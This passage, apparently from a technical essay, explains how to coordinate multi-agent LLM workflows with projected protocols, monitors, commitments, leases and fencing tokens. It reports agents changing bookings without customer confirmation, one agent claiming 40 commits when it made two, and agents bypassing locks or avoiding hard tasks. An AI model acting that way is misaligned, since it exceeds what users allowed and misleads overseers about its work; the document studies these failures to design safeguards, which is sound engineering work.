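The Orchestrator can now determine whether a critique is coming. Each sender-receiver pair has its own queue, so an early result stays in the Executor's queue until the Orchestrator is ready for it.

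The announcements, called control messages, carry a tag that ordinary messages can't contain, so a Reviewer can't switch the Orchestrator to the other branch by writing "no review was needed" in a critique.

Some workflows need control messages. Suppose agent A tosses a coin each round until it lands tails, and agent B has to carry out one step per round. Only A has access to the results, so B can't determine how many steps to take without a message from A.

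The local programs stay fairly small. Let $n$ be the number of participants and $|P|$ the number of constructs in the global workflow. Each construct adds at most one step to each local program, and each branch or loop adds at most two sets of $n-1$ control messages. The total size is therefore at most

$$n|P| + 2(n-1)|P| = O(n|P|)$$

For four participants, this is at most ten times the size of the global workflow.

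Researchers were deriving local programs from global descriptions long before language models. Session types describe the order and content of the messages in a conversation, so a compiler can check whether a program follows them. Multiparty session types start from one global type and project it onto each participant. But many versions work only if participants who aren't told about a decision behave the same way whatever was decided.

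*Monitoring Blackbox Implementations of Multiparty Session Protocols* (van den Heuvel, Pérez and Dobre, 2023) discusses an ordinary protocol that fails this test. A server tells a client either to log in or to quit. To log in, the client sends a password to an authorisation service, which reports to the server whether it was correct, and the protocol repeats. If the server chooses "quit", the authorisation service receives no message and keeps waiting for a password. Most theories of multiparty session types can't handle this protocol. In the language of Bollig and colleagues, the server would own the decision and announce it to the service as well, which requires an extra message.

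Choreographic programming also derives local programs from a global one. Bollig and colleagues consider HasChor, a choreographic library, particularly close to their work because it also broadcasts the outcome of each condition.

### What the theorems guarantee

Let $\text{Runs}(P)$ be the set of charts that the global workflow allows, and $D_P$ the set of local programs derived from it. Let $\text{erase}$ remove the control messages from a chart. The main theorem amounts to

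$$\{\text{erase}(M) : M \in \text{Runs}(D_P)\} = \text{Runs}(P)$$

The local programs can therefore produce every run that the developer described, and every run they complete is one that the developer described.

This doesn't rule out runs that get stuck before they are complete, so a second result covers those. Let $\text{Partial}(D_P)$ be the set of unfinished and finished runs of the local programs, and write $M \preceq M'$ if $M'$ continues $M$. Then

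$$\forall M \in \text{Partial}(D_P)\;\; \exists M' \in \text{Runs}(D_P):\; M \preceq M'$$

In other words, the agents can still finish from any point they reach. This wasn't true of the Orchestrator that took whichever message came first. Once it had processed the result before the critique, nothing the agents did next could make the run match the workflow.

The hard part of the proof is that one agent may have begun the second stage while another is still in the middle of the first. The key lemma, which Bollig and colleagues call the Zipper lemma, shows that the slower agents can always complete the first stage in a way that is consistent with what the faster ones have already done. Their Python implementation is called ZipperGen.

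All the results were checked with Lean 4, a program that verifies each step of a mathematical proof. The check covers the mathematical definitions of the language and the projection, but not ZipperGen's code, which follows these definitions closely but could still contain bugs.

### Testing the assumptions

The theorems assume that every node runs its projected program. In ZipperGen, ordinary code runs each program and calls a model only when it reaches an action. The model can't send a message out of turn because the code sends all the messages.

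If a developer instead pasted each local program into an agent's prompt, the guarantee would no longer hold. *Concordat* (Sikaroudi, 2026) tested how well models follow a simple rule about order. In the airline tasks of τ-bench, an agent must get the customer's explicit "yes" before changing a booking. The simulated customers answered the first request for confirmation with "I already told you what I want, just do it and stop asking", and said yes if the agent asked again.

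When the rule was only in the prompt, Claude Haiku 5.5 made changes without the customer's confirmation in 29 of 128 runs, and GPT-4.1 did so in 13 of 50. With cooperative customers, Haiku made no unconfirmed changes. The benchmark's scoring missed most of these violations. In one set of Haiku runs, 8 of the 13 tasks with an unconfirmed change still received full marks because the database ended up in the expected state.

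Concordat is a Python library that tracks the state of the conversation in code and offers the model only the tools that the protocol allows at that point. Agents using it made no unconfirmed changes, but this result was guaranteed because the same test for a "yes" unlocked the tools and counted the violations. The test checks for a few words such as "yes" or "yeah", so it would also accept "yes, but not that one".

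Neither model's success rate differed significantly with Concordat. Haiku passed 105 of 128 runs with it and 112 without it. In 11 of the 13 runs that only the ordinary Haiku agent passed, the Concordat agent had transferred the customer to a human, while the ordinary agent had made the change without permission. Hiding tools can also mislead a model. In an early trial, one treated an earlier result as unreliable because the tool that had produced it was no longer on its list.

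The theorems also assume that channels deliver every message, and in the order the sender sent them. If the Planner's control message got lost, the Orchestrator would wait for it forever. Queues make such a loss unlikely within one computer. ZipperGen can also store messages, decisions and results in a database, so a restarted workflow continues from its recorded history. Delivery is harder to ensure between companies.

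Actions must return values of the right type, which a schema check can enforce. The code also needs to specify what happens when an output fails the check. If it only rejects the output, the action returns nothing, and every agent that depends on the result can't continue.

Loops must also end. In an example from Bollig and colleagues, two models study a patient's notes and exchange opinions on a diagnosis, such as sepsis, until they agree or reach a maximum number of rounds. If they reach the limit without agreeing, the result is "unknown". Ordinary code counts the rounds and enforces the limit, but the theorem would hold without the limit. The theorem does not depend on what the conditions mean, so a loop counts as able to finish if its owner *could* choose to stop, even if the actual condition never lets it.

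The most serious gap is the handling of actions that never return. Suppose the Reviewer stops responding. The Executor's result is in the queue, but the Orchestrator is still waiting for the critique. This isn't a deadlock by the definition above, because the run could still finish if the Reviewer answered. Bollig and colleagues leave such actions, and the timeouts they require, to future work.

Adding a timeout in the wrong place would break the protocol. Suppose the workflow repeats for each new plan, and the Orchestrator stops waiting for the first critique after a day. If the Reviewer then sends it, the critique stays in the queue, and the Orchestrator will read it as the critique of the second plan.

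Putting the time limit inside the action would be safer. The code that runs the Reviewer's program could wait a day for the human, then return "no critique received" and discard any later answer. The Orchestrator would still get exactly one message per review, so the proof would still apply. This fails if the Reviewer's computer crashes, because nothing is left to send the substitute message.

### A poor protocol in perfect order

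In the review workflow, the Planner sends the plan to the Executor without waiting for the critique. Bollig and colleagues point out that the review affects the final outcome but doesn't block execution. If the plan is to delete duplicate customer records and the Reviewer notices that they aren't duplicates, the Executor will still delete them, and the warning will appear in the summary of the deletion. This can happen even though the workflow is free of deadlock and its local programs follow it exactly.

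That may be fine if the Executor only drafts a report. But with a refund, the Payer could send the money while the Verifier was still checking the order.

To make execution wait for the review, the developer would have the Reviewer send the critique back to the Planner. The Planner would then make a second decision, whether to send the plan to the Executor. Projection preserves this order, so the Executor can't start until the Planner has the critique and decides to go ahead. However, the Reviewer and the Executor can no longer work at the same time.

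The refund gate would still block a payment for an unverified order, but sending the order to the Verifier requires a workflow.

### Agents that someone else runs

Suppose the shop now refunds some kettles only after a courier has collected them. The courier company runs its own agent, and the shop cannot inspect that agent or choose its program. The shop can therefore no longer assume that every node runs its projected program.

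The shop can instead place a monitor between the courier's agent and everyone else. The monitor is a small state machine derived from the same global protocol. It compares each message with what the courier may send or receive at that point.

Van den Heuvel and colleagues showed how to build such monitors for participants whose internal workings are unknown. They proved that if each participant, together with its monitor, behaves correctly in its own role, the whole network follows the protocol. They also proved that the monitors don't change the participants' observable behaviour.

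These proofs assume that an unknown participant never works internally forever without sending or receiving anything, which again excludes a model call that never returns. They also assume that it is never ready to send and to receive at the same moment. An agent that could either wait for a reply or send a reminder would break the second assumption.

A monitor that detects a wrong message can drop it or raise an error. If it drops the message, the other agents never see it, but they may keep waiting for the right one. The monitors of van den Heuvel and colleagues raise an error, which spreads to the other participants and ends the session. This alerts everyone to the problem, but it also lets a single misbehaving agent stop the others' work. A hostile courier could do much the same by staying silent, and no monitor can prevent that.

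The monitor's location also matters, because the courier could alter one running on its own computer. *NEST* (Larsen, Scalas and colleagues, 2026) puts the monitors in programmable network switches, where the computers at either end can't control them. Each message carries a header with its session, sender, receiver and type. The switch looks up whether the message is allowed in the current state and drops it if not.

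A switch may see messages in a different order from the participants. In an example from Larsen and colleagues, a bookshop's information service asks a second service for reviews and then asks a third for details of the book. The information service sends both requests before it reads any reply, but the reviews may still reach the switch before the request for details does. A simple monitor would reject the reviews as premature. Larsen and colleagues build monitors that accept both orders, and prove that these monitors never reject messages from well-behaved participants.

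The system requires all traffic to pass through switches the operator can program, and each message has to fit in a single network packet. The packet limit would be awkward for language models, which often send long texts. The switch also bases its decision on the header, so a message of type "kettle collected" passes at the right moment whether or not the courier has the kettle.

### Laws enforced at each agent

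Minsky and Ungureanu, in *Law-Governed Interaction*, designed a more general system for agents that different organisations build and run. Every agent in a group has a controller, a trusted program that handles its messages. All the controllers carry the same set of rules, called the law. Each controller also keeps a record about its agent that the agent can't change directly.

A message from agent X to agent Y passes through both controllers:

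1. X hands the message to its own controller.
2. That controller applies the law, using X's record. It may update the record, change the message, block it or send it on.
3. Y's controller receives the message and checks that the sending controller used the same law. It does this by comparing a hash, which is a short code computed from the text of the law.
4. Y's controller applies the law again, using Y's record, and usually delivers the message.

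The main example is a database that many clients share. A client may send a query only if it has a positive budget, and each query uses one unit of that budget. Clients can give units to each other, and a regulator can create new ones. No central program has to monitor every query, because each controller needs only its own client's record.

The refund service could use the same idea to enforce Invariant 2 without a central gate. A regulator would issue one refund token per order, which agents could pass on but not copy. A Payer's controller would forward a payment request only if the Payer held the token, and would then destroy the token. Two Payers with the same order couldn't both pay, since only one could hold the token. This works only if the regulator never issues a second token for an order and the network never delivers a transfer twice. If a token got lost, the customer would have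 to wait for a human.

Controllers can also act without a message from their agent. In a second version of the law, a client that receives budget must send a query within ten seconds. If it doesn't, its controller returns the unused budget to the regulator. Minsky and Ungureanu call this an enforced obligation. The controller can do this because it holds the budget, but it couldn't do a physical task for its agent, such as collecting a kettle in the courier's place.

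Nobody has to join such a group, but a service can refuse all messages that don't come through a controller. The shop could accept collection reports from the courier's agent only if they came through a controller.

The system in the paper mainly addresses accidental violations, such as bugs or ignorance of the rules. Minsky and Ungureanu say that to protect against malicious agents, someone must also certify the controllers and the computers they run on, and controllers must sign their messages. Without these measures, the courier could run a fake controller that approved everything.

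### Commitments instead of a fixed order

A fixed order of messages may be stricter than the participants need. *Flexible Protocol Specification and Execution* (Yolum and Singh, 2002) discusses NetBill, a protocol for buying goods online. The customer asks for a price, the merchant quotes one, the customer accepts, and the merchant sends the goods in encrypted form. The customer then pays and gets the decryption key. A merchant who sent an unrequested offer, or let the customer try the goods first, would violate this sequence without harming anyone.

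Yolum and Singh define messages by the commitments they create instead. The expression $C(x, y, p)$ means that $x$ owes it to $y$ to bring about $p$. A conditional commitment, $CC(x, y, p, q)$, means that $x$ will owe $q$ to $y$ once $p$ is true. If the shop promises a refund for a returned kettle, it creates

$$CC(\text{shop}, \text{customer}, \text{returned}, \text{refunded})$$

When the kettle arrives, this becomes $C(\text{shop}, \text{customer}, \text{refunded})$, and the payment settles it. If the customer never returns the kettle, the shop owes nothing.

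The shop could also pay the refund before the kettle arrives. This ends the conditional commitment, and the customer doesn't owe the shop the kettle, because the customer never promised to return it. A shop that wants to allow early refunds should therefore get that promise first.

The party that owes something can create, discharge or cancel a commitment, or delegate it to someone else. The party that is owed can release the other from it, or assign the benefit to a third party. Cancelling needs further rules, since otherwise the shop could escape any debt by declaring it cancelled. Yolum and Singh note that cancelling usually creates a new commitment to make up for the old one.

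A run is complete when no unconditional commitment is still open. If one remains open at the end, its debtor has broken the protocol. Like the shop's progress rule, a commitment needs a time limit, such as "within 14 days", before anyone can say it has been broken. The method only identifies the unmet commitment, and someone else has to make the debtor fulfill it.

The participants also need to agree on which commitments exist. If the courier has reported the collection but the message hasn't reached the shop, the customer may believe the shop owes a refund while the shop believes it doesn't. *Tosca* (2017) describes how to generate protocols that lead agents to compatible conclusions about their commitments, even without a central record.

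This approach draws on an argument Singh made in the 1990s about how to tell whether an agent has followed a protocol. Some earlier agent languages defined messages by the sender's state of mind. For example, a sender could properly inform another agent only of something the sender believed. But an outside observer can't check what an agent believes, and two companies may build their agents so differently that "belief" has no common meaning. Singh concluded that a standard must be based on public messages and what they commit the sender to.

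The argument seems at least as strong for language models. A developer can ask the Verifier whether it believed an order qualified, but its answer is just another message. If the protocol makes "verified" a commitment to produce a matching database record, the shop can check whether the record exists.

Judging agents by their public messages does not distinguish an honest mistake from a lie, since both break the same commitment. The shop may want to know the difference, because it might correct an agent that made a mistake but exclude one that lied.

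### What today's standards enforce

Agent2Agent (A2A) is the best-known standard for communication between different companies' agents. Google introduced it in April 2025 and later contributed it to a project under the Linux Foundation. According to *Agent-Canary-Mas* (2026), a client agent in A2A gives tasks to a remote agent. Two other protocols are organised differently: ANP lets agents find and call each other without a central coordinator, while BCS coordinates them through a central service.

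In A2A, a remote agent publishes an Agent Card that describes its skills, address and security requirements. The client sends a message, and the remote agent either replies at once or creates a task with its own identifier. The task may pause while the remote agent waits for more information. It ends as completed, failed, cancelled or rejected.

A2A specifies the format of messages most precisely. According to *A2ABreak* (2026), version 1.0 defines the data in Protocol Buffers, a language from which software can generate code to read and write messages. The rules of behaviour use standard terms such as "must" and "should". They are instructions to developers and affect a running agent only if somebody writes code that follows or checks them.

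Christie, Singh and Chopra (2026), in *Strabo*, criticise A2A for describing its state machine in prose. They found it unclear, for instance, whether an agent may resume a cancelled task. They consulted the A2A site in August 2025, and version 1.0 does class "cancelled" as a final state. But a remote agent needn't support cancellation, so a courier may still arrive after a shop cancels a collection. According to the description of the cancel command in Google Cloud's *Package a2a.v1*, the client should expect no further updates "if supported".

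The standard also treats the remote agent as opaque, so the client can't see its tools, memory or reasoning. This lets competitors work together without revealing how their agents work. However, a "completed" status is only the remote agent's own report, which may be wrong. *What's New in A2A Protocol v1.0* notes that version 1.0 supports signatures on Agent Cards. A signature can prove who published the card, but not that the agent completed a task.

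Google also leads the Universal Commerce Protocol (UCP), which covers purchases by AI agents. It defines the fields of a checkout in detail but, according to Christie and colleagues, leaves the order of operations partly implicit. Suppose a customer's agent asks to change an order from two kettles to one, then asks to complete the purchase before the merchant has confirmed the change. If the second request arrives first, the merchant sells the customer two kettles. UCP works correctly only if the customer's agent waits for each reply before sending the next request, but this rule isn't explicit in the protocol.

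UCP requires idempotency keys, but the sample code creates a new random key for every request. This protects against a network that delivers the same request twice, but not against an agent that sends the request again.

Christie and colleagues rewrote the checkout in Langshaw, a formal protocol language that specifies who may take each action and which earlier actions it depends on. An adapter written in ordinary code works out which actions are currently possible and offers the agent only those. In their simplest version, the agent must cancel a checkout and create a new one to change it, so it is always clear which version the agent is completing. But an observer can't distinguish a customer who changed the order from one who gave up.

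The rewritten agent completed purchases with Google's sample merchant, which did not use Langshaw. A company can therefore adopt a formal protocol without waiting for its partners to do the same. However, the adapter controls only the company's own agent. In the kettle example, the shop would still need a monitor for the courier's messages, and a scan from its own warehouse before it treats "completed" as a reason to pay.

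## Dividing work, locking shared files and replacing stalled agents

A workflow that fixes the order of messages doesn't determine which agent does each piece of work. That choice arises when there is more than one Verifier. Suppose the shop has 300 refund requests waiting after a holiday sale and runs five copies of the Verifier. The copies have to divide the requests so that no two work on the same one, and if a copy stops halfway through a request, another has to take it over.

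### Assigned work and self-chosen work

Mieczkowski and colleagues compared two ways of dividing work. They asked teams of one to five agents, all running the same model (Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash or GPT-5.2), to write 20 short Python functions, each in its own file. The functions made up a library for mathematics, data analysis or drawing. Some of them formed a chain, in which each function needs the one before it. The chain had 2 functions in the highly parallel version of the task, 10 in the mixed version and 16 in the highly serial one. The remaining functions were independent.

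In the first experiment, ordinary code assigned all the functions before the work began and gave each chain to a single agent. In the second, the agents saw a shared task list each round and chose functions for themselves.

Amdahl's law limits how much any team can gain. Suppose a fraction $p$ of the work can be divided evenly among $s$ workers, while the rest has to happen in sequence. If one worker needs one day for everything, the team needs $1-p$ days for the sequential part and $p/s$ days for the rest, so the speedup is at most

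$$S(s) = \frac{1}{(1-p) + \frac{p}{s}}$$

If 90% of the work can be divided, five agents can be at most $1/(0.1 + 0.18) \approx 3.57$ times as fast as one, and no number of agents can be more than 10 times as fast. If only half can be divided, five agents can be at most 1.67 times as fast.

The teams with assigned work roughly followed this pattern, gaining most on highly parallel work and almost nothing on highly serial work. Their average speedup in the highly parallel version was 2.19, below the limit, though for Claude Sonnet 4.6 alone the shortfall was not significant.

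Teams that chose their own work did worse on two of the three main measures:

| Median | Work assigned by code | Work chosen by the agents |
|---|---|---|
| Speedup over a single agent | 1.36 | 0.88 |
| Failed tests | 4 | 19 |
| Straggler gap | 2.64 seconds | 1.42 seconds |

A speedup of 0.88 means the typical self-organising team was slower than one agent working alone. Adding agents to such a team raised its token use but not its speed.

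The straggler gap is how much longer the slowest agent in a round takes than the average agent. It was smaller when agents chose their own work, because a fast agent could pick up tasks that a slow one hadn't reached. This saved about a second per round, but that did not make up for the time lost elsewhere.

The transcripts show where some of that time went. In one run, three Gemini agents each claimed the first function, which formats numbers. One planned to round to two decimal places and another to three. The program called the models at the same time, so each wrote its claim before it could see the others'. In another run, a Claude agent reported that it was blocked, in the same words, for 13 rounds in a row. An idle Gemini agent spent several rounds congratulating a teammate.

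The comparison probably makes the self-organising teams look better than they were. The researchers repeated any run that reached the limit of 80 rounds, which happened only when agents chose their own work. They did this 91 times, 60 of them with GPT-5.2. Agents also marked their own functions as complete, and no code checked that the tests passed.

Mieczkowski and colleagues did not test a queue run by code, in which idle agents take tasks, each task has exactly one owner, and an owner that stalls loses the task. Their results therefore do not show that someone has to assign all the work in advance. The self-organising teams did have some help from code. The program refused claims on functions whose prerequisites weren't finished, and a lock stopped two agents from editing a file at the same moment. But the lock ended when the edit did, so an agent could still overwrite a teammate's finished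 file a round later.

### A queue with leases

For the refund service, such a queue would work as follows:

1. **List.** The coordination layer keeps a list of requests and offers only those that are ready for the next step.
2. **Atomic claim.** A free Verifier asks for work. In one indivisible step, the layer picks an open request, marks it as taken and records the Verifier as its owner.
3. **Lease.** The claim expires after two minutes unless the Verifier renews it. It also has a number, which rises by one each time the layer grants a new claim on that request.
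4. **Heartbeat.** While the Verifier works, the program around it sends a signal every 30 seconds, and each signal renews the lease.
5. **Expiry.** If the signals stop, the lease runs out and the request goes back on the list.
6. **Reassignment.** Another Verifier claims the request and gets the next number.

A worker has to claim a job in a single step. *HPC-vQPU* (2026), a design for distributing quantum-computing jobs, explains that if workers read the list and then update it in a separate step, two of them can see the same open job and both start it. The three Gemini agents made this mistake.

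Leases need to expire because a crashed agent can't release them. *LAP* (2026), a protocol for agents that operate laboratory instruments, uses leases so that a crash can't block an instrument indefinitely. Only the holder of an exclusive lease may submit tasks that change the instrument's state, but any agent can trigger the emergency stop without a lease.

Designers also have to decide whether ordinary code or the model sends the heartbeat. If code sends it, the heartbeat shows only that the program around the model is running, so the Claude agent that was blocked for 13 rounds would have kept its lease throughout. If the model has to send it, the model may fail to do so, as agents often did with the progress reports in *The Unreliable Progress Bar*. A reasonable compromise is to let code send the heartbeat but cap the number of lease renewals, so that even an agent that looks busy eventually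 loses the task.

Leases can protect files and running programs as well as tasks. *LeaseGuard* (2026) describes a broker, written in ordinary code, that checks each action an agent requests against the active leases before running it. The broker first works out which resource the agent means, because an agent could otherwise get around a lease by using a different name for the same file. It also treats a lease as stale if the program it protects is no longer healthy.

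### When the old owner wakes up

An expired lease doesn't mean that the old owner is dead. Suppose the computer running Verifier A freezes:

| Time | Event | Current claim number | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10:00 | Verifier A claims the request for order 5512 | 12 | Lease runs until 10:02 |
| 10:01 | A's computer freezes | 12 | Renewals stop |
| 10:02 | The lease expires | 12 | The request is open again |
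| 10:03 | Verifier B claims the request | 13 | B starts its own check |
| 10:04 | A's computer recovers, and A proposes "verified" under claim 12 | 13 | The gate refuses: old claim |
| 10:05 | B proposes "does not qualify" under claim 13 | 13 | The gate considers the proposal |

A does not detect that time has passed and still treats the request as its own. The gate can stop A's proposal only because the number is out of date. Kleppmann (2016), in a critique of Redlock, a popular locking algorithm, calls such a number a fencing token.

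The check on A's lease has to happen where the change takes effect. If A checked its lease just before submitting, the computer could still freeze between the check and the submission, as Kleppmann points out. The message could also be delayed on the way. In one incident at GitHub, the network delayed packets for about 90 seconds.

In Kleppmann's example, a storage server has no record of the newer claim until the new owner writes something. If A resumed before B had written anything, the server would accept A's write. The shop's gate avoids this if it checks proposals against the layer's own record of claims, which shows claim 13 from 10:03. The version check described earlier would not be enough, because B hadn't changed the order's record when A's proposal arrived.

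In *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, Jarmak (2026) applies the same rule to software teams. The check belongs at the shared branch of the code, the task record or the tool that acts on the outside world. Checking in the scheduler before handing out the task is too early, because the scheduler may be wrong about which workers are alive. Even if B's number is current, its proposal still needs the usual checks, because a current number doesn't make the proposal correct.

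Fencing can't undo an action that an agent has already sent outside the system. *Fault-Tolerant Budget Conservation in Distributed Multi-Agent Delegation* (2026) warns that a new claim number is never evidence that the previous owner did nothing. If Verifier A had booked a courier before its computer froze, B might book a second one. The courier's website doesn't check the shop's claim numbers, so the shop would have to route all bookings through its own gate.

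Kleppmann distinguishes locks that save effort from locks that prevent damage, and only the second kind needs this much care. If two Verifiers check the same order, the shop wastes a few cents, so a simple lock that occasionally fails is good enough. Payment needs a stricter lock because two Payers paying for the same order would break Invariant 2. For such locks, Kleppmann recommends a system that keeps several machines in agreement, or at least a database with reliable transactions. Jarmak thinks one such database is enough for a modest number of agents.

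### How well such queues work

Jarmak's review of 164 scholarly works found no controlled evidence that assigning repository work dynamically beats a good fixed schedule. *Improving the Efficiency of Language Agent Teams with Adaptive Task Graphs* (Mieczkowski, Ku and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to testing this. Its system, LATTE, keeps a shared graph of tasks and dependencies. A lead model drafts the graph, and workers can add tasks they discover. Idle workers claim any task that is ready, and an orchestrator resolves conflicting claims. If a worker is inactive for too long, a heartbeat check alerts the lead model, which decides whether to take the task back.

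Teams of five agents, running Claude Sonnet 4.6 or GPT-5.2, analysed a dataset, fixed bugs and extended a text-processing library. The researchers ran 10 trials for each combination of task, model and team structure. The table gives averages, which for tokens and time include only successful trials.

| | LATTE | Fixed plan | Lead model assigns all work | No lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 80% | 58% | 70% | 74% |
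| Tokens | 148,000 | 297,000 | 379,000 | 419,000 |
| Minutes | 3.5 | 6.0 | 5.9 | 3.7 |

LATTE was not significantly more accurate or faster than the teams without a leader, but those teams used nearly three times as many tokens. Their agents also overwrote each other's work 35.4 times per trial, compared with 4.3 times in LATTE. The slowest 5% of tasks took at least 294 seconds with the fixed plan and at least 130 seconds with LATTE. The lead agent took a task back in 36% of trials.

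The fixed plan was just as accurate in the library task, where the team knew all the functions in advance. This suggests that flexible assignment helps most when agents discover what needs doing as they work. The refund service may gain less from it because its steps are always the same, though it still needs to replace a stalled Verifier.

LATTE changed several things at once, including what each agent could see, so we can't tell how much of the gain came from the claims. It also differs somewhat from the queue described above, because the lead model has to notice the alert and act on it. With a lease, the task becomes available again even if no model responds.

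Agents that manage their own workload often take on too little. *AOS-Bench* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) sent coding agents a stream of tasks to complete on one machine with limited memory and processing power. All five systems tested scored 13 to 23 points lower on heavy workloads than when they did the same tasks one at a time. Agents that started tasks strictly one after another left 73% of the heavy workload unclaimed, but more elaborate management didn't necessarily help.

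The order in which a queue serves work may matter less than having a queue. Jarmak replayed eleven weeks of records from a fleet of agents, covering 1,286 pieces of work. Serving the oldest first gave a priority-weighted completion time of 6.84 hours. Three rules that were more elaborate each gave about 6.70 hours, an improvement of 2%, and Jarmak adopted none of them.

### Reports from large coding teams

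Companies have tried these ideas with far more than five agents, though without control groups. Lin's *Scaling long-running autonomous coding*, a January 2026 report from the coding-tool company Cursor, describes running hundreds of agents on one project. At first, all the agents had equal rank. They read a shared file to see what others were doing, and had to lock the file to claim a task or update its status.

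Agents held the lock for too long or forgot to release it, and some changed the file without taking the lock. Twenty agents did about as much work as two or three would have, because most were waiting. According to Lin's follow-up, *Towards self-driving codebases*, more prompting didn't help. The locks had no effective enforcement, so they worked only when agents followed the rules.

Cursor then dropped the locks and rejected any write based on an outdated version of the file, which kept agents from overwriting each other's work. This was more robust, but agents still avoided hard tasks and made small, safe changes, which a version check can't prevent.

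Dividing the agents into planners and workers worked better. Planners break the project into tasks and can hand a large part to a subplanner. Each worker takes one task, works on its own copy of the code and sends back a report. A planner has no information about whether a worker has taken a task, or which one. Models therefore define the tasks, and the surrounding system distributes them.

The team made about 1,000 commits (saved changes to the code) an hour at its peak. Lin removed an "integrator" that checked every change for quality, because hundreds of workers were waiting for it to review their work. Requiring every commit to be free of errors also slowed the team badly, since one typo could send many agents to fix the same problem. Cursor instead accepted a small, steady rate of errors and recommends a clean-up before release.

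That is sensible for a web browser under construction, but not for the shop's payments, because later clean-up can't undo a second payment. The shop's gate should also be much less of a bottleneck than the integrator was, because it compares a few fields with a database record and different orders don't have to wait for each other.

Locks worked better in Anthropic's *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* (Carlini, February 2026), in which 16 agents worked on a compiler, a program that turns source code into something a computer can run. To claim a task, an agent added a text file named after the task to a shared folder managed by Git, the standard tool for tracking code changes. If two agents claimed the same task, Git rejected the second claim, and the second agent had to choose another task.

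This gave each task its own lock, so agents working on different tasks didn't have to wait for each other. That may explain much of the difference from Cursor's first attempt, where every agent needed the same file. Lecture slides from UT Austin show how to do the same without Git, using a command that creates a folder and fails if the folder already exists.

Carlini's locks did not expire, however. Each lock was a text file that the agent deleted when it finished its task. One agent accidentally shut down the program that kept it running. If an agent did that while holding a lock, its task would stay locked until somebody deleted the file.

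The team had no lead agent and wrote 100,000 lines of code that could compile the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system. The work took nearly 2,000 sessions and cost just under $20,000. Willison reports in *The Claude C Compiler* that Chris Lattner, who has built several well-known compilers, reviewed the code and compared it to the work of a strong undergraduate team.

The locks didn't help when the work couldn't be divided. Compiling the kernel was one giant task, so all 16 agents ran into the same bug, fixed it and overwrote each other's fixes. Carlini solved this by compiling most of the kernel's files with an existing compiler and a random selection with the new one, so that different agents found different bugs. Unlike the locks, this raised $p$ in Amdahl's law, the share of the work that can be done in parallel. Claude Code now offers teams of agents that claim work from a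 shared list, but Anthropic's documentation recommends a single session for sequential tasks and for edits to the same file.

Lin's *Agent swarms and the new model economics*, from later in 2026, compares Cursor's old system with a redesigned one on the task of rebuilding the SQLite database from its manual. With the model Grok 4.5, the old system produced more than 70,000 merge conflicts (clashes between two agents' changes) before Cursor paused it in its second hour. The new system produced fewer than 1,000 in four hours and passed 80% of a test suite that the agents had never seen.

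The redesign combined code and models. A neutral agent now resolves merge conflicts, because workers tended either to overwrite the other change or to abandon their own. When a worker flags a file as bloated, the system blocks new commits to it until another agent has split it up. Cursor also prompts planners not to leave the same decision to two branches of the project. In the old run, 1,173 agents touched the most contested file, which had 7,771 conflicts. The most contested file in the new run had 47. Cursor made these changes together, so the comparison doesn't show which mattered most.

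Bernstein, an open-source scheduler for coding agents, keeps models out of scheduling altogether. According to Bernstein's *Why Deterministic Orchestration*, the scheduler's predecessor had a model managing 12 agents. The manager repeatedly stopped working, despite 350 lines of instructions against this in the prompt, and the other agents ran out of tasks until a human stepped in. Only about three of the 12 agents did real work, and one that claimed 40 commits had made two.

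In the new version, code gives each agent a few tasks to start with, watches its heartbeat and returns stalled tasks to the queue. It also checks work before accepting it as done, for example by confirming that the tests pass. The developers acknowledge that this scheduler can't revise a plan that turns out to be wrong. They call the story of the sleeping manager an anecdote and have not published the data. Still, the lease in the refund service would have limited the damage, because it frees a request without waiting for a manager to notice the stall.

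### Making every request end

A lease frees a stalled request, but it doesn't guarantee that the request ever ends. If a customer's photo file crashes every program that opens it, each Verifier will claim the request, crash and leave it for the next one. The coordination layer therefore limits the number of attempts.

Suppose step $i$ allows $k_i$ attempts of at most $T_i$ minutes each, with a pause of $W_i$ minutes between attempts. Then the steps together take at most

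$$\sum_i \bigl(k_i T_i + (k_i - 1) W_i\bigr)$$

With three steps, three attempts per step, two minutes per attempt and one-minute pauses between attempts, this comes to 24 minutes. The total excludes the time a request waits for a free agent, which has no limit after a holiday sale. The shop therefore also needs a deadline for the whole request, say an hour, that applies regardless of which step the request has reached.

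Jarmak adds two rules about attempts that time out. The layer must record them as failures, because treating a timeout as success would start the next step without its inputs. It should also record a retry as a new attempt at the same task, so that a late answer from the first attempt can't replace the result of the second. Limiting retries also helps when the model provider is overloaded, because five Verifiers that retry constantly will make the overload worse.

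When the attempts or the hour run out, the layer needs a default outcome. Defaulting to REFUSED would deny honest customers their refunds whenever the Verifier broke down, and defaulting to PAID would let a fraudster collect a refund just by making the Verifier stall. ESCALATED is safer because it leaves open whether the customer deserves a refund.

These rules guarantee an ending but not a correct one, as three cases show:

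- Order 5512 qualifies, but all the Verifiers are down. After an hour the request ends as ESCALATED, and a deserving customer is still waiting, now for a human.
- The Verifier misjudges a photo within 20 seconds. The request ends as PAID, well before the deadline, and the shop has refunded a kettle that wasn't broken.
- The deadline arrives while the gate is waiting for the bank's reply. The request ends as ESCALATED, although the customer may already have the money. The human who takes over has to ask the bank before doing anything else.

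All three satisfy the progress rule, but if too many requests end the first way, they will queue for the shop's staff instead of its agents.

The time limits are guesses, since a silent Verifier may have crashed or may just be slow. Suppose 1% of healthy checks take longer than two minutes. A two-minute limit would then cut off about three checks in 300 that would have succeeded. If the slowness is random, only one request in a million will time out on all three attempts. But if those checks are slow because the customers wrote very long messages, all three attempts will time out, and the three requests will go to a human after nine wasted calls to the model. A ten-minute limit would let some of these checks finish, but each crashed Verifier would then hold up its request for ten minutes.

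No choice of time limit prevents both kinds of error, but the shop can reduce the harm they do. Kleppmann advises letting only liveness depend on timing, so that a badly chosen timeout may slow a system down but never lets it do something forbidden. The refund service follows this rule for its two invariants. If the layer wrongly times out a slow Payer, the gate still rejects the old claim, and the second Payer can't cause a second payment.

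### Restarting after a crash

The deadline works only while the coordination layer is running. If the layer keeps its timers in memory and the computer it runs on crashes, every open request loses its deadline.

Durable execution engines such as Temporal, AWS Step Functions and Azure Durable Functions prevent this by logging the result of each step in a workflow. After a crash, the engine runs the workflow's code again from the beginning, but uses the logged results of finished steps instead of repeating them. The code soon reaches the point where it stopped and continues from there.

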